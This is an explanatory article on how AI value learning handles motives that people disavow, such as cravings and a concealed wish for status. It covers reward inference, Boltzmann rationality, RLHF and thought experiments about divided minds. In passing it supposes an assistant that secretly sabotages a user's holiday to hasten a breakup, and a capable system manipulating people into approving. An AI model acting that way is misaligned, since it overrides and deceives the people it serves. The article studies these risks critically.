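# Disavowed Human Motives in AI Value Learning

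## Predicting a motive and serving it are different things

Value learning is AI research on inferring what people want from their behaviour, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. A recommender that learns from clicks does a crude version of this, and so does a company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval. The evidence is flawed because people do some things out of motives that they reject, or would reject if they saw them plainly. These disavowed motives can include cravings, prejudices and a wish for status. Anyone who builds a value learner has to decide whether it should represent such motives, and whether it should ever act to satisfy them.

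A woman says she wants to read in the evening, but most evenings she watches short videos instead. She is aware of the pull of the videos and wishes it would go away, which makes it an unwanted motive. Reading is her endorsed preference, the one she approves of when she reflects on it. Psychoanalysts call a craving like hers egodystonic, meaning that the person feels it as foreign to the self. Translators coined the term in the early 1920s for German words that Sigmund Freud had used in a 1914 essay, where he discussed instincts that conflict with the ego.

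Suppose a man gives £50 to a hospital appeal when his colleagues can see the amount and £20 when nobody can. Something besides concern for patients motivates him, presumably a wish to look generous. If he sincerely believes he thinks only of the patients, and would disown the other motive if he discovered it, that motive is unrecognised. If he knows why he gives the extra £30 but tells everyone it is for the patients, the motive is concealed. He disavows it in speech but may be comfortable with it in private. His donations and his answers to a direct question are the same in both cases.

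These differences affect what a system should do next. The woman disavows her behaviour in her own words, so a system that acted on them would be doing as she asks. The donor who does not recognise his motive has said nothing against it. A system that corrected for it would contradict his sincere account, and a system that told him about it might change him, or might find that he doesn't mind, in which case he never disavowed the motive. The donor who conceals his motive has not asked anyone to rid him of it. He would mind being exposed, and his public denial is poor evidence of what he would choose in private. Real people have such motives too. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) point to a large psychological literature on automatic responses that people do not want on reflection, including bias towards their own group.

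### How a machine learns what someone wants

Most value learning aims to learn a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or action by how much the person wants it. Writing one by hand is hard for a complicated task. For a self-driving car, a designer would have to define a comfortable ride and specify when the car may cross a double line. So researchers try to infer the reward function from what people do.

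Inverse reinforcement learning is the oldest method of this kind. It starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) posed the problem for behaviour assumed to be optimal. A learner might watch people drive and estimate how much weight they put on speed, distance from other cars and smooth braking. The estimate always depends on an assumption about how people choose, because behaviour alone is consistent with many reward functions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

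Companies train chatbots on a different kind of evidence. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, which tends to give higher scores to the answers raters chose. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to the economists' theory of revealed preference, in which an observer infers people's preferences from their choices alone. It also objects that current methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

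Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both driving and rating, although the two activities look very different. In each case the person picks from a set of options. The rater has two, while the driver's options include every route and manoeuvre he could have carried out but didn't.

### What the standard rule does with inner conflict

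The formula is known as Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a'))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a. U(a) is how much she wants it, which the learner is trying to estimate. The function exp makes every value positive and stretches the gaps between them. The sum Σ runs over every available option a', so that the probabilities add up to one. β, usually called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks what she wants most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the least committal description of someone who, on average, gets within some margin of the best available reward. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

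The woman with the book has two options, so only the difference in U between them matters, and the odds of her choosing videos over reading are exp(β × difference). If she watches videos on eight evenings out of ten, the odds are four to one, so β times the difference is about 1.39. With β at 1, videos are worth 1.39 units more to her than reading; with β at 0.5, they are worth 2.77 more. No positive value of β puts the book ahead. If she has a better fortnight and watches on only three evenings out of ten, the book is ahead by about 0.85 (at β = 1), and the three lapses count as random slips.

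She may feel the same kind of craving and the same kind of regret in both cases. Yet the rule counts the craving as noise if she gives in to it on fewer than half the evenings, and as a preference if she gives in on more. The formula has one U and one β, and no term for a second motive that conflicts with the first.

Adding her statement to the data does not create such a term. Jeon and colleagues treat language as one more kind of choice that reflects the same reward function, so a learner given "I want to read" and eight evenings of videos would fit a single U to both as well as possible, arriving at some compromise between them. The donor presents a similar problem. If the learner has no variable for whether anyone is watching, it will combine his £50 and £20 gifts into one middling estimate of his generosity. If it does have the variable, it will infer that he values giving in company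 more than giving alone. That is accurate as a prediction, but it leaves open whether anyone ought to act on it.

The same problem arises when chatbots learn from people's ratings. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave an example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A person with an addiction would ideally like to be rid of it, but dislikes being told in the moment to stop, and so gives a higher rating to the answer that feeds the habit. "Misspecification" in the title means that the learner's model of how people choose is wrong, so its estimate of what they want is wrong too.

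### Representing a motive without adopting it

A learner can represent many facts about a person, but its target is only the preferences it acts to satisfy. It uses the rest to predict what the person will do or to correct for distortions in the evidence.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the commander wants to know how far away the nearest object is. The speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, so the calculation has to include all three. Including salinity doesn't make finding salt a goal for the submarine. The pull of short videos can play the same part in a model of the woman's evenings. A learner has to include it to avoid misjudging her, but can then subtract its effect and still treat reading as the target.

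A system can also serve a motive that it has no representation of. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry starts ordering large bags. Its software represents neither the craving nor the owner's effort to limit it, but the pantry serves the craving by predicting what he will eat and supplying it.

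Dragan makes the corresponding point about language models. Ten years ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that people care about the house of cards on the table. A modern model will very likely give the right answer if someone asks it. Her present worry is that this knowledge sits in the model while developers train on a target taken from flawed human feedback, and that they have no dependable way to move the one into the other. (Asking the model directly was not yet reliable, she said in 2024, because small changes of wording could flip the answer.)

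Representing a motive correctly is harder than predicting behaviour. A learner that models the woman as loving videos may predict what she does tonight as well as one that models her as having a craving she resents. Their predictions differ when something changes, for instance when she leaves her phone in another room or someone offers her an app that blocks the videos after nine. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on inferring hidden quantities from data, argues that we should trust an inferred value when it supports good predictions across a wide variety of situations, including ones unlike those in the training data.

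### Four ways to handle a disavowed motive

A designer who expects disavowed motives in the data can treat them as noise, or can represent them and then discount them, serve them, or ask the person about them.

Treating disavowed motives as noise is the simplest approach, and it works better than one might expect. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that the noisy rule can approximate many known systematic biases if the learner estimates β from data, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that noise cannot account for departures that run consistently in one direction. A nightly craving is such a departure. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if the rule fails to explain behaviour even when the researcher knows the reward, nobody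 can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour.

Discounting requires some way of telling which choices to distrust. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias had shaped each pairwise choice. They then gave each choice its own β, equal to logistic(k(θ − D)), where the logistic function maps any number to between 0 and 1, θ is the level of suspicion at which discounting sets in, and k controls how sharply it does. Suspect choices get a β near zero and hardly affect the reward model. When simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four, models trained this way still picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. But every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as unbiased, and there is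 no such answer to whether a woman should spend her evening reading. They also left out stereotyping because they classed it as a social bias.

Other researchers assume which motive to discount. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a dual-system model, in which a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one jointly produce a choice. They explicitly take the deliberate side's preferences as the person's actual ones. But they don't think a good host would ban potato chips from a party just because guests eat them on impulse.

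The case for serving a disavowed motive is stronger than the word "disavowed" suggests. What people do when they have to give up time or money may be better evidence of what they want than what they say. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), grants that revealed preferences have the advantage of resting on data a system can get. But he doubts that they have any authority over what the system ought to do, and he warns that behavioural data can carry entrenched discrimination. Whether to serve a motive may depend partly on the motive. A charity that prints its donors' names serves their concealed wish to look generous, and the hospital gets another £30 while the donor is privately content. A system can also serve a motive partially, as with the small bags of Doritos. At the other extreme, *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on people as bundles of conflicting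 parts, imagines an assistant asked to find a nice holiday for a couple. The assistant works out that the user secretly wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup.

Asking people leaves the decision to them. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue that going along with people's choices does little about their mistakes, while steering everyone the same way ignores how much people differ. They propose algorithms as thought partners that help each person work out what he or she would settle on after reflection. Asking everyone about everything would be expensive, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest surveying a small sample and applying the pattern to similar users. The survey might show, for example, that fifty-year-olds deeply regret the Doritos while teenage athletes mostly don't.

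How much the machine can learn by asking depends on the kind of motive. The woman can answer at once and already has. The donor who does not recognise his motive will answer sincerely but leave it out. The donor who conceals his motive has every reason to tell the machine what he tells his colleagues, unless he trusts that they will never read the reply.

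## Thought experiments about a divided mind

A drinker who says he wishes he could stop may hate his craving, or he may be hiding a preference he is happy with. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that much talk about self-control hides preferences of this kind. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, took up that suspicion in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He and the people who replied to him argued from imagined cases and introspection, and later writers on AI alignment invented entire agents for their thought experiments.

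### The drinker and his excuses

Caplan imagines a man who drinks until he loses his wife and children. If he sincerely prefers the alcohol, he still has a reason to say he was a fool, because people pity a repentant drunk and recoil from one who says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can go on drinking whichever he says. Alexander calls this explanation the Cynic's Theory of akrasia (weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement). The ordinary view, which he calls the Naive Theory, is that the man really does want to stop, but something in him overrides the wish.

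As Caplan tells it, the man has a concealed motive. Alexander doubts that weak will usually works this way, and his main evidence is his own procrastination. He never catches himself thinking that he would rather browse Reddit and has fooled everyone into believing he would rather study. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which would be pointless if he only wanted to look studious. Dieters, he adds, don't get out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty. (He admits in a footnote that he could be saying all this to make a good impression.)

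Alexander considers a version of the Cynic's Theory in which the conscious mind believes its own story, on the grounds that people deceive others better when they have first deceived themselves. One commenter objected that this hypothesis was popular but hard to test and had little evidence behind it. Alexander argues that if the drinker is sincere, the Naive and Cynic's theories describe the same facts. The conscious mind determines what he says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. A Naive theorist thinks the unconscious mind is hijacking his actions, while a Cynic thinks the conscious mind is hijacking his account of himself. They disagree only about which preference to call real, and therefore about whether to change his drinking or what he says about it.

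Caplan had also pointed to the lack of interest in Stickk, a service that lets people stake money on keeping their resolutions, arguing that people who wanted to change would sign up. Alexander replies that whatever wins when the man decides whether to drink would presumably win again when he decides whether to use Stickk, so both theories predict few customers.

The equivalence depends on the man being sincere. A liar could behave differently when he thought nobody was watching, and he would have no use for a cure he could take in secret. A value learner could look for differences like these. If the drinker is sincere, though, more data would improve the learner's predictions without establishing which side it should take.

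### Whether the conscious side should win

Alexander sides with the conscious mind. He writes that conscious minds can reason, respond to morality and have experiences, and he sees no reason to care what unconscious minds think, since they do none of this. One critic was surprised that he gave the central question a single sentence, and questioned why those features should decide it. The critic also thought Alexander had assumed the answer by describing conscious goals as the person's own and unconscious goals as the genome's.

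Alexander defended himself with examples. He doesn't believe in ghosts, but something in him still flees haunted mansions. He has obsessive-compulsive disorder and may feel he has to close a door eighty-two times before he is comfortable. He doesn't think that urge deserves the respect he gives a full human being, and most of his other unconscious urges seem to him more like it than like anything rational. The critic answered that comparing the conscious and unconscious minds requires evidence about both, and that the conscious mind has its own biases. This seems right, since Alexander's examples are all urges he already considered foolish.

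A commenter called pjeby rejected the division. He argued that a person has one set of preferences, and that the drinker prefers to drink and also prefers that nobody think he does. Saying one thing and doing another is, on this view, the best compromise the drinker's brain has found. He therefore thought it more useful to work out what the drinker gets from drinking, since there might be a better way to get it. The woman who watches videos instead of reading may be getting a rest that a book doesn't give her, in which case an assistant could help her rest another way. Alexander replied that wanting something still differs from wanting to want it. He would do some things more and others less if he had unlimited willpower, and he thinks that marks a real distinction.

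Treating every action as a preference leads to odd conclusions. Caplan argued that a person who washes his hands compulsively would stop if someone held a gun to his head, and so must prefer to wash them. A commenter answered that a man with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another said that, by the same reasoning, a willow prefers to lean with the wind. That would describe the willow's behaviour correctly, but it gives nobody a reason to help it lean.

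The economist Robin Hanson, whose writing on hypocrisy lay behind much of this discussion, said he had argued for "trying to find a compromise to make peace between the conflicting parts of yourself". He denied having said that the unconscious mind was right and the conscious mind wrong. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. The department tells a high-minded story about what the company does and can sometimes stop the boss from doing something that would look terrible, but profit drives most decisions. People who notice this in themselves can try to live up to their ideals or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Hanson thinks most people who try harder mainly add layers of self-deception, and he advises them to accept that their motives are less ideal than they wish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI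 alignment, replied that his mind might well contain pressures he didn't choose, but that he had still chosen his ideals, and his job now was to enforce them.

In 2011, Alexander returned to the idea of compromise and argued that you can only bargain with something that can keep a bargain. It might suit everyone to build empty villages for tornadoes to destroy if they would leave the real ones alone, but tornadoes can't make deals. He argued that unconscious urges can't either, because they are tendencies rather than preferences. He imagined a dieter who feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie were taken away, the dieter would have no wish to press a button that put one straight into his stomach, but he would press a button that removed the urge without hesitation. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse a button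 that removed the wish. Alexander allowed that giving in to urges occasionally may be sensible, much as foresters burn small areas to prevent larger fires, but foresters do this because they understand fires, not to keep a bargain with them.

Designers could approximate the green button by offering the woman the app that blocks her videos and seeing whether she installs it. But commenters described desires that don't fit Alexander's pattern. One wrote that someone who wants heroin will think up new ways of getting it, but would also press a button to be rid of the desire. Another hated his own procrastination but avoided techniques for overcoming it because he feared they might work. His urge resists removal, as the boy's ambition does, even though he disavows it. If the woman turned down the app, that alone would not show that she endorsed the videos.

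### An agent with two sets of goals

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI alignment, invented a simple agent in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) and specified how it works. The agent has an unconscious part, the master, and a conscious part, the slave. Anyone who claims to have a method for extracting people's preferences can try it on this agent and see whether the output looks right.

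The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power, but it can act only through the conscious part, either by causing it pleasure and pain or by changing what it values for its own sake. The conscious part chooses the actions. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it value. Normally it is unaware of this influence. Pleasure and pain seem to follow certain events, and its interests sometimes change for no apparent reason. Dai imagines a number theorist whose obsession with mathematics is really a route to status. One day he has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy, unaware that his unconscious part is still pursuing status and power.

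The model explains several human traits. Most people want pleasure but wouldn't want a wire in the brain that produced it constantly, and they can't quite say why. In Dai's model, the unconscious part gives the agent an aversion to the wire because a person attached to one has little chance of sex, status or power. The mathematician can honestly say that he isn't seeking status, because the part of him that speaks doesn't know that he is. Such an agent can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and then lose interest in altruism once its power is secure. The model also explains why people seem to value such a range of things for their own sake, from abstract art to model trains. It leaves out weak will, as Dai points out, so it bears more on unrecognised motives than on cravings.

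Even with a complete description of the agent, a value learner would have to choose a target. One option Dai considers is to treat the agent as a single individual, which suggests that the unconscious part's goals are the real ones and that mathematics is only a means to them. If the hospital donor worked like this, his assistant would look for whatever gift would impress the most people. But only the conscious part is supposed to be conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part is also in charge from day to day, so it could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part could delete its altruism.

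Serving only the conscious part avoids that difficulty, but the conscious part's preferences aren't stable. A learner might devote itself to number theory if it studied the mathematician in spring, but to politics if it studied him in autumn. This much randomness seems wrong to Dai. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people fall in love partly by chance and, on reflection, want the person no less. Another raised the case of a boy. Putting his conscious part in charge permanently would leave him stuck with sweets, Xbox games and the belief that girls are icky. Someone replied that this would be good for the boy. The replier was glad he no longer had such tastes, but said that losing them had been a disaster close to death for the child he used to be.

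The remaining target is a compromise between the two parts. Dai thought this best represented Hanson's position, but wasn't sure he understood the reasoning. One commenter, apparently Hanson, explained that the unconscious part adjusts the conscious part's values slowly and imprecisely, and that the conscious part suffers because it can't anticipate the changes. Both could gain if the conscious part held values that needed less adjusting because they were closer to the unconscious part's ultimate goals. The drawback is that hypocrisy helps win friends and allies, so a more honest agent might lose some.

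Dai then asked whether the conscious part would owe the other part anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI with values the conscious part chose. The commenter doubted that either part of a human mind could function without the other. Taking over would mean redesigning the mind, and he found it hard to have reliable opinions about that. His explanation relies on the two parts having to coexist. If an AI could free one from the other, the case for compromise would need a moral argument, which he didn't give.

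Other commenters thought the model was wrong about people. They argued that no part of the mind can decide to withhold pain on a particular occasion because pain would be bad for status, and one pointed out that if it could, torture wouldn't hurt. Some suggested that the real master was evolution, which shaped human pleasures and pains long ago and doesn't respond to what each person does with them. One described people as slaves whose masters are dead, and felt no obligation to treat the remains as a separate person. Dai replied that he had meant the unconscious parts of a living mind. If the critics are right, there may be no unconscious agent to serve or bargain with.

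The critics' point doesn't solve the problem for the agent Dai described. He specified both parts' goals and how they interact, and readers still disagreed about which goals to serve. A thought experiment can show that a designer with a complete psychology of a person would still have to choose the AI's target.

### Minds with more than two parts

A mind may also have more than two parts. In *Hypocrisy*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that brains consist of specialised systems with different functions, some of which work more or less at cross-purposes. A liking for cheeseburgers, for example, conflicts with other likings. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single self that produces both what a person says and what they do. If he is right, there may be no unified conscious side for a value learner to support.

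Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, hoped that one part of the divided mind might be more suitable than the others. Drawing on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, he described three systems that each assign values to a person's options. One plans by using a model of the world to predict where an action will lead. Another relies on what paid off before, so a rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese keeps pressing after someone has poisoned the cheese. A third produces built-in reactions, such as moving towards food even when an experimenter has made the food recede in response.

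Muehlhauser suggested that on reflection he might accept the planning system's preferences as his own values and reject those of the other two systems as crude approximations. People's choices are inconsistent, but the planning system might contain a "hidden" utility function, a consistent scoring of outcomes much like a reward function. He cautioned that nobody yet knew how the brain combines the three systems, or whether the planning system is consistent.

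A learner could then use all three systems for prediction and only one as its target. Yudkowsky warned that this was suspiciously convenient, because love and friendship might belong to the two systems that Muehlhauser proposed to reject. A commenter added that people may get much of their enjoyment from instinct and habit, so they might not enjoy a world built to their plans. One reply was that people would, on reflection, want their minds redesigned to take pleasure in getting what they wanted. But the AI would then be changing people to fit a target that was supposed to come from them. Another commenter observed that natural selection had acted only on the three systems' combined output, which gives no reason to trust any of them in isolation.

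Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, used a looser model of the mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). His best guess is that the mind contains many subsystems, each of which tracks a variable such as hunger or social status and prompts action when that variable departs from a desired level. He says he has no formal training in neuroscience and is more confident in the research questions he draws from the model than in its details.

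The behaviour of such a mind depends on how its parts interact, and need not maximise anything. Kulveit's analogy is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player has clear goals, but the sequence of outcomes doesn't in general maximise any one utility function. If people are like this, the single U in the Boltzmann formula may not correspond to anything a person wants. Kulveit expects the problem to be worst where very different parts are involved. For example, people may trade money for shares fairly consistently, but exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations.

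Kulveit distinguishes four things that aligning an AI with a mind like this could mean:

- The AI could learn from what the person does or approves of, without asking questions. It would then hear only the outcome of the inner conflict, and a very capable system might manipulate the person into approving.
- It could ask questions as well, which lets it reach parts of the mind that lost the conflict.
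- It could model the whole mind, including the way the parts settle their disagreements. But if it then worked out what the person would want with greater mental resources, some parts might grow faster than others and the settlement might change.
- It could aim to do whatever the person wants it to do, and take on part of the job of working out what that means. It might settle on serving one part in a self-consistent way, but there may be several such solutions and no reason to prefer one.

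A commenter found the list confusing and had expected more familiar options, such as stated and revealed preferences. Learning from behaviour and modelling the whole mind both sounded to him like imitation. He was also more optimistic than Kulveit. He thought that if the mind were a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, a designer would only need a reasonable way to divide the benefits between them.

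That assumes the designer can find out what each part wants, and asking may be unreliable. Kulveit argues that a carefully crafted question can give a voice to a particular part, or change how much power each part has over the answer. If someone asks the woman at breakfast how she'd like to spend her evenings, she will say reading, but if the app asks at ten at night whether to play the next video, she may well say yes. Both answers are honest, and a system that controls when and how it asks can influence which one it gets. Asking people can therefore leave much of the decision to whoever writes the questions, rather than to them.

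Kulveit also worries that many alignment proposals deal only with the conscious part of the mind, which narrates and rationalises what a person does. He calls this part the rider and the rest of the mind the elephant. If the rider largely keeps track of society's rules, an AI that learns from it may mostly learn social norms and miss other things the person cares about. A person's preferences may also consist largely of wanting to have preferences that suit the other people he simulates in his head, so it might be easier to learn from five people who interact closely than from one of them alone.

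Alexander trusted the conscious mind partly because morality informs it, while Kulveit distrusts it because social rules shape it. People can find it hard to tell these two influences apart in their own minds. Suppose someone says she wants to read more, and says so because everyone she respects reads. Following Alexander's rule would still mean helping her read more, but Kulveit would want to know whether the wish was her own or her friends'.

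### Why some desires feel like one's own

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers an explanation of the feeling of ownership in *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026). He uses the word valence for how attractive or unattractive a thought is, and he distinguishes the thought of an action from the thought of oneself doing it. Someone may like the thought of himself taking an ice-cold shower and intend to take one, then find the shower too unpleasant to step into. Conversely, a man trying to quit smoking may dislike the thought of himself smoking but still be attracted to the cigarette.

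Attraction is enough to start the man planning. In a later essay, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes says that any idea with positive valence naturally leads people to think about how to make it happen. If the cigarette is at the bottom of his father's bag, the man may take everything out, get the cigarette and put everything back. Afterwards he might say he did it unthinkingly, which is odd for a plan with several steps. In Byrnes's account, he did think about getting the cigarette, but he never had the thought of himself getting it. This account fits the heroin example better than Alexander's claim that urges are mere tendencies.

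According to Byrnes, people count a desire as their own when they notice themselves planning to satisfy it. If they are planning to resist it, as when they try not to scratch an itch, it feels like an urge from outside. Noticing the planning brings in the thought of oneself, and if that thought is unpleasant, the planning becomes unpleasant too and tends to stop. The desires people own therefore tend to be those that reflect well on them. One exception is the tired person who says "screw being my best self," goes to bed, and treats the wish to sleep as entirely his own.

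Byrnes argues that owned desires and intrusive urges both come from the same brain, and that the inner self that seems to have the desires and suffer the urges doesn't correspond to anything real. If he is right, the woman's feeling that reading is what she really wants is good evidence of what she plans for and how she likes to see herself, but it can't be a true self's report of its preferences. The feeling therefore doesn't settle whether an assistant should help her read, though there may be other good reasons to help, and philosophers have proposed several.

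### Behaviour that may need no second motive

These accounts begin with people who act against what they say they want, and explain it by dividing the mind or its desires. Sometimes a simpler explanation may do. One of Alexander's commenters described a hungry rat that sees food on the far side of an electrified floor. A fairly stupid rat waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would, and then crosses. A smarter rat crosses at once, because it will have to cross eventually and waiting only adds to the pain. The commenter thought he put off his homework the way the first rat put off crossing. In his view, he wanted to have done it but didn't want to do it, and he delayed because he was bad at weighing the two, not because he had a hidden preference for leaving it undone.

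In other cases there may be no conflict. Alexander imagined a wealthy liberal who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. A commenter replied that one person's car makes no noticeable difference to the environment, and that she could reasonably believe that only collective action would help. If so, a learner can infer very little from her driving about how much she cares about the environment.

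The review *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?* (2011) describes the basic argument for unconscious motives as an inference of this kind, since they supposedly best explain weak will, impulsive behaviour and apparent self-deception. Critics have challenged that argument on theoretical, empirical and conceptual grounds. Thought experiments can't answer these critics, because the author of an imagined case decides what is in the mind it describes. Dai's agent has a hidden desire for status because Dai gave it one. The hospital donor might have one too, or he might think his colleagues will give more if they see him being generous.

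## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A value learner that watches the hospital donor sees some gifts of £50 and some of £20. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that more than one account of his motives would fit however many gifts the learner observed, and that the right account need not be the simplest. The argument applies to any learner that starts with no assumptions about how people's desires lead to their actions.

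### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. Her behaviour is written as a policy π, which lists what she does in every situation. A pair fits if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what she does.

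If the learner already knows π in full, its task is as easy as possible. It can predict everything the human will do, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split π into p and R.

For any policy, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy. Suppose the reward function implies that the woman with the book wants most to iron shirts, and the planner ignores it and always produces her actual behaviour. This pair fits her behaviour perfectly, even though it implies that she never acts on her strongest desire. The paper calls the proof of the general result trivial. As a consequence, whatever the learner does for her, the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

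### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists often favour the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest, even though this rule seems like it should remove things like a passion for ironing that never affects anything. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

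Suppose that the woman watches videos whenever her phone is within reach and reads whenever it isn't. Then all of these fit:

- **Indifferent.** Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner simply outputs her behaviour. She wants nothing, and this is just what she does.
- **Greedy.** Whatever she does in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational, and wants videos when the phone is near and the book when it isn't.
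- **Anti-greedy.** Whatever she does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and the planner takes the lowest. Every choice she makes is the worst one available by her own standards.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that program. A sensible pair would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would also contain many judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and between people. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible pair to be longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this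 as a conjecture, and their argument is mostly qualitative.

Simplicity provably can't settle the sign of the reward function. If we take the sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse every reward, and have the planner reverse them again before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish a woman who loves reading from one who hates it and is bad at avoiding it.

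A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

A value learner acts on the reward function alone, so a bad split between the reward function and the rest of the model can do harm even when every prediction is right. One might object that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and then put the whole history into the laws. But physicists use the laws and starting conditions together to make predictions, so an odd split needn't matter to them.

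### A craving that adds two units

As before, the woman watches videos on 80% of evenings, which makes them worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than the book if β is 1 and she has no bias. Now suppose that a craving adds 2 to the pull of the videos without adding anything to their value. If ΔV is how much more the videos are worth to her, and c is the strength of the craving, then

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = β(ΔV + c)

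With β = 1 and c = 2, ΔV is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so the book is worth about 0.61 more than the videos. Both accounts predict videos on 80% of evenings. Observing ten thousand more evenings would measure the left side of the equation more precisely, but the right side would still have three unknowns. With β still at 1, any craving stronger than 1.39 makes the book worth more. The book is also worth more if β is −1 and there is no craving, which would mean she tends to choose the option she values less.

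*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person leaves the same record of behaviour but would prefer different actions. A method that uses only the record must treat the two worlds alike, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one. In at least one of the worlds, it is therefore wrong at least half the time.

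*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves that behaviour alone can fail to reveal a particular bias. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results. Suppose the woman enjoys half of all videos but remembers 60% of the rest as enjoyable. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased woman who enjoys 80% of videos, provided that both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. In simulations, classifiers used to identify biased users from their actions were right 50% of the time.

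### Data that could break the tie

Observing a different kind of choice can help tell the two explanations apart when more observations of the same kind can't. Suppose the woman must choose today between the book and the videos for tomorrow evening, and can't change her mind later. If the craving affects only immediate choices, she should pick videos about 35% of the time, because the book's value to her is 0.61 higher without the craving. If she has no craving, she should still pick them 80% of the time.

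People sometimes reverse their choices as time passes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the usual example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day.

If the woman picks videos for tomorrow only 35% of the time, the account without a bias is wrong. But a new account now fits as well as the craving does:

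| Account | Value of videos compared with the book | Bias | Videos chosen for tonight | Videos chosen for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | +1.39 | None | 80% | 80% |
| Craving | −0.61 | Adds 2 to the pull of videos tonight | 80% | 35% |
| Wishful planning | +1.39 | Takes 2 off the pull of videos tomorrow | 80% | 35% |

On the third account, she is right about what she wants tonight, but she overestimates how much energy she will have tomorrow when she plans for it. To treat her choice for tomorrow as evidence of what she values, a learner must assume that being away from the temptation improves her judgement more than it makes her forget how tired she gets.

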